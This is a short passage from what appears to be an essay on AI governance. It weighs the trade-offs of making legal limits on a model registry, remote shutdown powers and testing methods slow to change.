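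Making these limits slow to change would also delay a responsible steward. If a new kind of dangerous model needed very little compute, officials might urgently want records that the registry's designers had deliberately left out. Delay is therefore easiest to justify for a power like remote shutdown, which has few proper uses and could be misused to silence a newspaper overnight. It is harder to justify for a testing office's methods, which have to change as quickly as the models do.
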